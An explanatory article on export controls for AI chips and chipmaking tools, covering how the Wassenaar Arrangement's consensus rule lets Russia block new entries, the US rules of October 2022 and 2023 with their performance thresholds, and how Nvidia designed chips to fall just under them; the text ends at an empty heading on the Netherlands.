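# AI chip export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement: the United States, its allies and Russia's veto

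## How the Wassenaar Arrangement works and what Russia has blocked

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which 42 states agree which weapons, and which civilian goods with military uses, should need government permission to export. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators reached the founding agreement in 1995, and it has had a small secretariat in Vienna since 1996. Its members include the United States, nearly all European Union countries, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine and Russia. China and Taiwan are not members.

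The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide everything by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Russia has blocked several since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the same years, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, the European Union and others have put controls on AI chips, or on the machines that make them, without the Arrangement's agreement. Russia's veto is only part of the reason. The Arrangement's founders never meant it for aiming controls at China, and its members disagreed about China long before Russia began blocking changes.

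### Licences, lists and the chip supply chain

An export licence is a government's permission for a seller to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Governments require one only for certain goods, which they describe in technical terms on a published control list. An exporter whose product fits one of the descriptions has to apply. Most descriptions are based on measurable properties, so a laser may need a licence only above a certain power. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, and their decision on the same item may differ by country.

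The forum keeps two lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks and warships. The other list covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Chips and chipmaking equipment fall mostly under two of its nine categories, electronics and computers.

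Specialists now call these lists multilateral because they come from a broad forum open to any state that meets its criteria. A control that a small group of like-minded states adopts together is plurilateral, and one that a single state adopts alone is unilateral. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives the two standard reasons for not acting alone. A control works badly if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, and the exporting country loses business if a foreign competitor takes the order, which specialists call backfilling.

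AI chips raise both worries, because no country makes them alone. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. The fast memory next to the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States sell machines that deposit, etch and inspect the thin layers of a chip. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms sell machines that compete with some of these and complement others. ASML in the Netherlands dominates lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. It is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines have Japanese competitors.

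Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors but is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members, and so is Russia. Russia has no leading company at any step of the chip supply chain, but members cannot add a new chip entry to the control lists without its consent.

### From CoCom to a forum with Russia in it

The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule comes from CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. By January 1950 the United States, Britain, France and six other West European states had agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and CoCom, a committee of experts, maintained them. At its largest, CoCom had 17 members: the NATO allies except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

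As Casey describes it, CoCom had no treaty and no means of enforcement. Its members drew up lists together, each member wrote them into its own law, and changing a list required everyone's agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement still works this way, but it lacks a stronger power that CoCom had. A CoCom member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to the East needed unanimous consent for an exception, so every government could veto the others' sales of those goods. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

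CoCom worked in near-total secrecy. The US government did not admit it existed until 1953, and the committee never published its lists. Scholars later reconstructed them by comparing national lists. The secrecy helped governments whose voters might have objected, and it made Soviet retaliation harder to justify.

CoCom's members were allies and decided by consensus, but they disagreed about how much to control. American officials often wanted a near-total embargo. The Europeans, who traded more with the East, went along with this during the Korean War, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing to release goods without a clear military purpose. For most of its existence, CoCom controlled the narrower range of goods that the Europeans preferred.

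After the Soviet Union collapsed, many US allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. In November 1993 its members agreed to end it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its control lists nationally while they negotiated a replacement, provisionally called the "New Forum". Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. Russia was one of the world's largest arms exporters, so a forum meant to restrain arms transfers could have done little without it.

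Because Russia, the West's former adversary, was a member, the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document commits members not to direct the forum against any state or group of states, and not to impede genuine civilian trade. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reproduces the text, which states that the purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and of the technology behind them, wherever they occur. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off without consensus, and the 33 founders settled the text only in July.

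In practice, the Arrangement had targets at first. Casey quotes a 1996 speech in which Lynn Davis, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that all the participating countries had national policies against supplying arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Washington had insisted on these policies. China was not among the four, and William Reinsch, then the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, explained why at a US Senate hearing in April 2000. He said that for the most advanced economies in the Arrangement China was "an important market, not a threat", and that some members wanted China to join, according to a South China Morning Post report carried in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

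Sources disagree on whether China ever applied to join. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the newspaper that China had never applied. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that China applied in the 2000s, but that the application stalled because members had doubts about its record on proliferation. China would need the consent of all 42 members to join.

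The new forum was also weaker than CoCom because members cannot veto each other's licences, and no rule forbids one member to make a sale that another has refused. If the item is on the sensitive part of the dual-use list, a government that approves a sale which another member denied in the previous three years only has to notify the rest within 60 days. With this gap in mind, the Senate Banking Committee in 2001 called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the export control regimes.

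In 2018, SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it. The listing gave the United States no say in whether the Dutch government granted the licence, so US officials had to lobby the Dutch directly.

### How an item gets onto the list

To propose a new control, one or more participating states draft a technical description of the item, with thresholds. The Arrangement's selection criteria include whether countries outside it can supply the item and whether governments can control the item effectively. These criteria pose problems for chips because Taiwan is not a member and China's chip industry is growing.

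The draft goes to the Experts Group, which handles the lists and which the Netherlands has chaired since January 2025. Policy questions go to a separate General Working Group. Both groups prepare recommendations for the Plenary, where all 42 states normally meet once a year, in December. If the Plenary agrees, the new text becomes public almost immediately. The 2025 meeting ended on 4 December, and the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that the revised lists were published the next day.

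At that point nothing has changed for exporters, because the lists are only politically binding and each government has to write them into its own law. Britain does this by statutory instrument, and European Sanctions' *UK updates export control lists in line with Wassenaar Arrangement* (2023) notes one laid before Parliament on 10 March 2023. The European Union took longer over the most recent round. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU added the forum's 2025 decisions to its dual-use list in September 2026. Nobody had objected to these changes, but they still took nine months after the Plenary, in addition to the time experts had spent on the drafts.

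The founding document requires consensus for every decision, so a member can block a proposal either when the Experts Group chooses what to recommend or when the Plenary makes the final decision. Members do not vote, so a majority cannot overrule a member that objects, and that member does not have to explain its objection publicly. Members have sometimes adopted minor amendments by a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline, but a single objection can block those too.

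When a delegation at the expert stage questions a threshold or asks for another year of study, it can be hard to tell whether it is being careful or trying to block agreement. Bromley and Maletta point out that negotiations over new entries are often lengthy even without a Russian veto.

The veto also has limits. Removing an entry from the list takes consensus, as adding AI chips would, so Russia cannot remove the control on EUV machines by itself. Under the founding document, each state decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer, and no clause prevents a state from controlling more than the list contains. A government whose proposal fails in Vienna can therefore still enact it at home.

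A government whose proposal is blocked loses the wide adoption that an agreed entry brings. An agreed entry commits all 42 members to require a licence, including members such as India and Türkiye that seldom join Western trade restrictions. Many states outside the forum also copy its published lists, which is why the secretariat puts them online. Even China has said publicly that some of its own controls, such as those on drones, come from the Wassenaar list. The European Union has long built its common list from those of Wassenaar and the other regimes. If an item is blocked, none of these controls follow automatically, and a government that wants it controlled elsewhere has to ask each country separately.

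### Why nobody can expel Russia, and why it stays

The founding document has rules for admitting members but none for expelling or suspending them, so the other members had no procedure for expelling Russia after the invasion, though that was the obvious remedy. Adding a rule for expulsion or suspension would need Russia's consent, like any other decision, and so would switching to majority voting.

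Officials have discussed ways around Russia's veto. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which traces the talks to a January 2024 meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Participants considered either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an arrangement now called "Wassenaar minus one".

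The Wassenaar Arrangement is not based on a treaty, so no court would stop the other 41 members from meeting without Russia under another name. But they disagree about Russia. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2024) counts 39 states in the Global Export Control Coalition, which has restricted exports to Russia and Belarus since 2022. Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye belong to Wassenaar but have not joined that coalition. A forum that excluded Russia this way might also lose some of these members, which would make it much more like a group of US allies. Proposals for an entirely new regime have won little support among governments so far.

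Russia's reasons for staying have to be inferred, but the founding document suggests several. Membership places few obligations on Russia. A footnote in the document records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help them choose what to control, rather than one they must enact. (The footnote also covered France until 2009, when France asked to be removed.) Membership also gives Russia a veto, access to the members' confidential exchanges, and a seat in the technical discussions where Western governments explain which technologies worry them.

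Membership also protects Russia. Participating states report their refusals and sensitive sales only when the buyer is in a country outside the forum, as Russia would be if it left. While Russia remains, the other members cannot easily use the forum against it. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report cited by The Star, members that want to restrict dual-use sales to Moscow have to justify the restrictions through other mechanisms.

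Russia still runs its own export controls. Global Trade Alert's *Russia* (2026) records a government resolution of 25 March 2026 that added goods to Russia's dual-use list, effective in June. It is unclear whether these additions follow Wassenaar's.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

Before the war, Russia's presence did not by itself rule out agreement on controls at the leading edge of chip design. In December 2021, in the last round before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia and the other participating states agreed to add several new technologies to the dual-use list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, put four of them into American law in August 2022. Two were gallium oxide and diamond, materials for chips that withstand high voltages and temperatures. The third was software for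 designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure that manufacturers have adopted for their most advanced processors. The fourth concerned a type of combustion for engines.

SIPRI judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had severely affected the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the three regimes to which both countries belong. The Wassenaar Plenary still met in person at the end of 2022, and SIPRI recorded small numbers of list changes in every regime that year. Wassenaar members also agreed on a new head of the secretariat, the Hungarian diplomat György Molnár. That appointment required Russia's consent, as does the annual budget, so Russia could have done much more damage than it did.

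India chaired the Arrangement in 2023, and the Plenary met on 30 November. SIPRI's review of that year found that the three regimes with Russian members struggled to agree on public statements, chairs and new categories of controlled goods, but still managed incremental updates. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, note that the missile regime and the nuclear group failed for a second year running to agree on a public statement after their plenaries. Wassenaar's chair did issue one, perhaps partly because its statements have gone out in the chair's name since 2014, rather than in the name of the Plenary as a whole.

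The 2024 round is the strongest evidence that Russia's blockade is not total. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and their components, and on technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printers. Members also clarified an entry on substrates for semiconductor manufacturing, the wafers on which chipmakers grow further layers of crystal. Russia let these modest changes through nearly three years into the war.

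The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covers the meeting of 3 and 4 December 2025, held under a Japanese chair. It announces no new controls, although the chair had announced some a year earlier. Members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant.

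The statement does not cover the proposals that failed. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the chapter on 2025 in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that Russia vetoed several proposed additions and that a growing number of states, and the European Union, then adopted controls on the same items.

In March 2025, according to Bromley and Maletta, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contacts with foreign governments. They say the United States was, "until recently", a leading member of all four export control regimes. Drafting the control lists depends on engineers and licensing officers who know the subject and attend meetings, so American absence would slow the work even if Russia had no veto.

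South Korea took the chair for 2026. The Plenary due that December was to mark the forum's thirtieth anniversary. By 5 December, no account of its outcome had appeared.

### What is known about the blocked items

Little information about the vetoes is public. Bromley and Maletta write that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They also name three fields in which members discussed controls at Wassenaar and then adopted them nationally or through the European Union: quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). They do not say which field each failed proposal concerned, but the overlap must be large, since an item that had gained consensus at Wassenaar would not have needed a separate national control.

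National lists are a second clue to what the experts had drafted. When the European Union revised its list in September 2026, it added both Wassenaar's agreed decisions and further commitments that EU member states had accepted within the forum. Together, the new entries included equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks (the patterned plates that carry a chip's design), machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. The changes that the chair announced in December 2025 included nothing of the kind. Entries like these are probably the closest thing to a published copy of the experts' drafts, though a government can alter a draft before enacting it.

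The confidentiality rule covers everything else that members exchange or discuss, so outsiders cannot see who sponsored a proposal, what thresholds it contained, at what stage it failed, what grounds Russia gave or whether Russia objected alone. A government with commercial doubts about a control on chipmaking tools could keep quiet and let Russia take the blame. There is no public evidence that any did, but the rules would hide it, and the history of CoCom and of the Arrangement's early years gives some reason to wonder.

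The record shows that Russia has been selective. In 2024, Wassenaar members agreed to control technology for making metal powders for 3D printing, while other controls on additive manufacturing ended up on national lists. Without the drafts, we can only guess why Russia accepted some controls and not others.

Bromley and Maletta are fairly hopeful. They argue that the regimes have kept functioning and that specialists can still work out a control at Wassenaar even when the Plenary cannot adopt it. They have a point, since states that start from the same draft are more likely to end up with compatible laws than states that start from nothing. But drafting controls is a much smaller role for the forum than adopting them, and it works only for proposals that somebody brings to Vienna.

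It is unknown whether any member proposed the most consequential controls, those on AI chips, in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States imposed controls on AI chips bound for China in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and two months before that year's Plenary. No public document shows that it had first proposed the chip thresholds in the Arrangement's Experts Group. If no member proposed them, Russia had no chip controls to veto. A rule that singled out China would have been out of order under the Arrangement even if Russia had not been a member.

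## The United States acts alone: the chip rules of October 2022 and their revisions

On 7 October 2022 the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the machines it would need to make them. Most applications would face a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security described its chip control as unilateral and committed to replacing it if one of the multilateral regimes adopted its own, but none had done so by the end of 2025.

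The United States could try this alone because chipmakers everywhere depend on American suppliers. SWP, a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, estimated that American companies supply 42 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and nearly all of its chip design tools. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology, through a provision known as a foreign direct product rule. Without that provision, the control would have missed most of Nvidia's products, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

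### What the October 2022 rule covered

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of computing power. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Bit length matters because a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter and less precise. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip had several modes, BIS used the highest score.

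The condition on data links reflects how developers train large AI models. They spread the work over thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to each other, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Computers and circuit boards that contained even one controlled chip also needed a licence.

BIS set separate rules for supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. Exporters needed a licence for a wide range of components and equipment if they knew the items were going to a Chinese supercomputer. One company later complained that this requirement could stop the shipment of an ordinary laptop. BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations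 already on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. They included the National University of Defense Technology, whose Tianhe supercomputers BIS believed China was using in work on nuclear explosives.

The controls on chipmaking were partly a list of machines, such as certain tools for depositing thin layers of metal, and partly a restriction on factories. The press release of the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds for a factory:

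- processors with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely its features are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

If an exporter knew that a factory in China made any of these, it needed a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, for the factory's chip production. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories owned by multinationals.

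The last part of the rules required "US persons", meaning American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a licence before helping such factories, even with goods that contained nothing American. Help included shipping or servicing a foreign machine. BIS based this on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. That power had generally applied only when the person knew of the weapons link. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, had made such links too hard to see.

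The controls on tools took effect immediately, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and the computers containing them.

### Why the forum's measure of computers missed AI chips

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list already had an entry for powerful computers, and the United States had copied that entry into its own list. The entry uses a measure called adjusted peak performance. To calculate it, an exporter takes the rate at which each processor in a computer operates on numbers of 64 bits or longer, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. In October 2022 the limit was 29 weighted teraflops, and it was about to rise to 70.

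This works well for machines that simulate nuclear explosions or the flow of air over a missile, where small rounding errors can build up and spoil the answer. AI models tolerate rounding much better, so the designers of AI chips devote most of the silicon to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which adjusted peak performance does not count. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip in wide use in 2022, does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones, or about 17.6 weighted teraflops, well below the limit. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market, does about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 0.9 weighted teraflops. A computer would need 78 of them to reach the new limit of 70.

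The two measures also apply to different things. A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which one to use, and the agency answered in the preamble to its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The limit in the American chip entry applies to a single chip, whereas adjusted peak performance adds up the performance of all the processors in a computer, and some computers could exceed both limits. Buyers who import chips one by one and assemble the computer at home are therefore a problem mainly for controls based on the whole computer.

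To control AI chips, the United States therefore needed a new entry with a new unit of measurement, not just a different number in the existing one. Wassenaar's experts would have had to study the new entry, and all 42 members would have had to accept it.

### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

The A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently drawn the thresholds around this chip, which it had already restricted. At the end of August 2022, Nvidia told investors that a government letter required a licence, with immediate effect, to send the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China or Russia. In its October release, BIS mentioned such restrictions on individual companies among the steps leading to the rule.

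In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing power as the A100, so it also scored 4,992, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. Nvidia also made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

BIS concluded within the year that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the condition on links, and it renamed the computing score total processing performance. It also added a measure of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres. Under the revised rule, a chip for data centres needs a licence if it has either

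- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800. Each would still need a licence, because its density would remain 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. Cutting it into four would avoid the licence requirement, because each chip would score 1,248, below the floor of 1,600. But the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which costs money and slows the system down.

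BIS also created a lower tier for chips it considered less dangerous but still useful to a buyer with enough money. This tier covered chips with a total processing performance between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips not meant for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fell outside both tiers unless their total processing performance was 4,800 or more, in which case the seller had to notify BIS.

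Nvidia responded with the H20, which does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, which is 32 points under the lower tier's first threshold. A chip can also fall into that tier because of its density, which is its performance score divided by its area. The H20 is a version of the H100 with much of its computing circuitry switched off, but the idle silicon still counts as area. Its density is therefore 2,368 divided by 814 square millimetres, or 2.91, which is below the limit of 3.2. As a result, Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification. A much smaller chip with the same score would have exceeded the density limit, because a score of nearly 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 3.2. That is close to the largest chip that today's lithography machines can print in one piece.

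The table applies both rules to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

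The H20 was also better at running finished models than its score suggests, though it was weak for training them. Neither rule counted the speed of a chip's memory, and the H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes per second, roughly twice as much as that of the best A100. When a model answers a user's question, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer more than arithmetic speed does.

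The 2023 revision also widened the geographic reach of the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, lists a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chinese firms had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also began to require licences for exports to other countries that it thought might serve as transit points, though it would normally grant these licences.

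### From refusal to conditional sales

The H20 stayed legal for about a year and a half. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for it, and for any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it acted because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It again imposed the rule by letter, without publishing a new threshold. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use.

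The administration reversed itself within three months. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Critics doubted that this was lawful, because the Act under which BIS issues licences forbids it to charge for considering an application. Few sales followed, partly because the Chinese authorities were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

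In December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. By total processing performance, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times as powerful as the A100, the chip BIS had drafted the first rule to keep out of China. BIS carried out the decision in January 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS replaced the presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets criteria on security, testing and production. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, while Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both.

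The H200 still needs a licence because the thresholds of October 2023 remain in force, but applicants can now expect a different decision. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026. A year earlier, it had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

These reversals are hard to reconcile with a consistent purpose. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips, rejecting the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. The 2026 policy, which lets China buy the H200 but not its successor, looks much like a return to that older aim.

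### What the Export Control Reform Act requires

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, four years before the chip rule, Congress set out a procedure for controlling new technologies and gave the executive its first permanent authority over dual-use exports outside an emergency. As Casey notes, Congress also declared in the Act that multilateral controls are the most effective kind and that the United States should take part in multilateral export control bodies. Under the U.S. Code, one purpose of the controls is to carry out commitments to the multilateral regimes.

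Lawmakers had practical reasons for this preference. In 1999 the United States put stricter controls on satellites than other countries. According to SWP, the American share of the satellite market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade, and the US government concluded that the controls had protected nothing.

Section 1758 of the Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Government agencies jointly identify these technologies after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Department then sets controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries, such as China, that are under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The Secretary of State "shall propose" that the relevant multilateral regime add the technology to its list.

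If the regime has not done so within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. Nothing in the section makes the control lapse. Congress required the government to ask the other members, but not to obtain their agreement or wait for their answer before imposing a control of its own.

The three-year period predates the Act. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, an analysis by a Washington law firm, traces it to a 2012 BIS procedure that let the agency control a previously uncontrolled item by itself, so long as the government worked to make the control multilateral within three years. When the procedure and the Act were adopted, Russia was not yet blocking proposals over Ukraine, but American officials and legislators already assumed that the regimes might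 be slow to agree to new controls or might reject them.

The Commerce Department was slow to start the procedure. It asked the public in 2018 and 2020 how to define emerging and foundational technologies, then did little with the answers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* summarises a report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, criticised the department for failing to carry out the law.

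BIS issued the October 2022 rule under its general powers in the Act rather than section 1758, explaining that the need to counter China's actions was too urgent for the notice and comment period that the section requires. BIS did not discuss a further legal effect of this choice. The duty to propose a control to the regimes applies to technologies that the government has identified under section 1758, so, read literally, the Act did not oblige the Secretary of State to propose the AI chip thresholds to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the three-year period did not begin. BIS made its promise to give way to a multilateral control voluntarily.

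### Did Russia's veto cause the unilateral turn?

Russia's veto may have led the United States to act outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in October 2022, only months after Russia invaded Ukraine. SWP described the Arrangement as frozen because of Russia's actions. Casey links the American interest in smaller groups of like-minded states to the difficulty of reaching consensus in the existing regimes. Officials in Washington could reasonably have expected Russia to oppose a chip control. A government that expects a veto may not propose a control at all, which would leave no record of the veto's effect.

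The forum was also slow, though Russia was only partly to blame. If all 42 members had adopted the October rule's thresholds at the Plenary in late 2022, the new entry would have been out of date that same day, because Nvidia had already announced the A800. Members would have needed a second consensus to remove the condition on links, normally a year later, and then more months to change their national laws. BIS made the same correction by itself in one year, and many people in Washington thought even that was slow.

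There is good evidence that the United States did not try the Wassenaar Arrangement first. After the October 2022 rule, a commenter asked BIS to renumber the new entries because their numbers belonged to a series that the US list normally uses for multilateral controls. BIS refused, replying in October 2023 that the items "will be submitted to the Wassenaar Arrangement for adoption as multilateral controls". The future tense most naturally means that the United States had still not proposed the controls a year after imposing them, in which case Russia could hardly have vetoed them before October 2022. The reply also weakens the idea that an expected veto had deterred the United States, since Russia's obstruction was well known by 2023 and BIS still planned to submit the items.

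The reasons officials gave at the time concerned China and speed. In the release of 7 October 2022, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to its surveillance of its own citizens. Neither official gave deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement as a reason, and the rule's preamble did not either. On its own, this omission is weak evidence that the deadlock played no part, because officials announcing a measure against China had little reason to mention Wassenaar procedure, and they may have mentioned it elsewhere.

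When companies complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Proposing the controls at the Wassenaar Arrangement would have given 42 governments more than six months' notice. The forum's discussions are confidential, but Russia would have taken part in them, and it had no obvious interest in keeping the plan from China. Russia's membership would therefore have been a reason to avoid the forum even if Russia had promised never to use its veto.

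The United States had also been acting alone against Chinese technology companies for years. It put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for its supercomputing work in February 2015. In 2019 it blacklisted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and in August 2020 it extended its rules to foreign-made chips bound for the company. During this period Russia was still agreeing to new entries on the Wassenaar lists, including the software for gate-all-around transistors in December 2021. BIS cited its adoption of those entries in the October 2022 release as one of several recent steps. The United States was using both unilateral and multilateral controls, depending on the task.

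The Wassenaar Arrangement was poorly suited to this task. Kevin Wolf, who had been in charge of export licensing policy at the Commerce Department under President Obama, addressed the problem a year before the chip rule in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* (2021), prepared for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He argued that multilateral export control regimes, and the national laws that American allies had built on them, almost never provide a mandate to deal with "strategic or great-power competition issues". Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead was such an issue. Wolf still wanted to use the forum, and suggested that its core members first agree among themselves on new items to control and then seek a multilateral control.

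Most of the October rule also consisted of measures that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not adopt. It could in principle have listed AI chips and chipmaking tools, but it could not have set a presumption of denial for China, restricted 28 named Chinese organisations or forbidden Americans to service foreign machines in Chinese factories. The United States would have had to take those measures under its own law, whatever Russia did.

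Other members might well have refused the list entries too. BIS said that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies before the announcement, but SWP observed that the controls went ahead without their explicit consent. European governments had joined the sanctions on Russia but were reluctant to use the same tools against China, and Germany was especially anxious to protect its trade. Reports of a deal with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment came only in January 2023. If the two allies that mattered most needed months of separate negotiation, the 42 members would probably not all have agreed by the end of 2022, even if Russia had not objected.

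On this evidence, Russia's veto probably did not cause the October 2022 decision, although the expectation of a veto may have made it easier. The veto better explains why the controls have stayed outside the Wassenaar Arrangement since. BIS said in 2023 that it would submit them, Russia has vetoed several proposals, and the European Union has since put some advanced computing chips on its own list, based on commitments its member states had accepted in the Arrangement. If Russia blocked an entry for these chips, its veto kept the other members from being committed to require licences for them. Even with such an entry, the United States would still have decided for itself whether to refuse the chips to China or, as it has since January 2026, allow the sale of some of them.

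## The Netherlands: lithography controls negotiated with Washington

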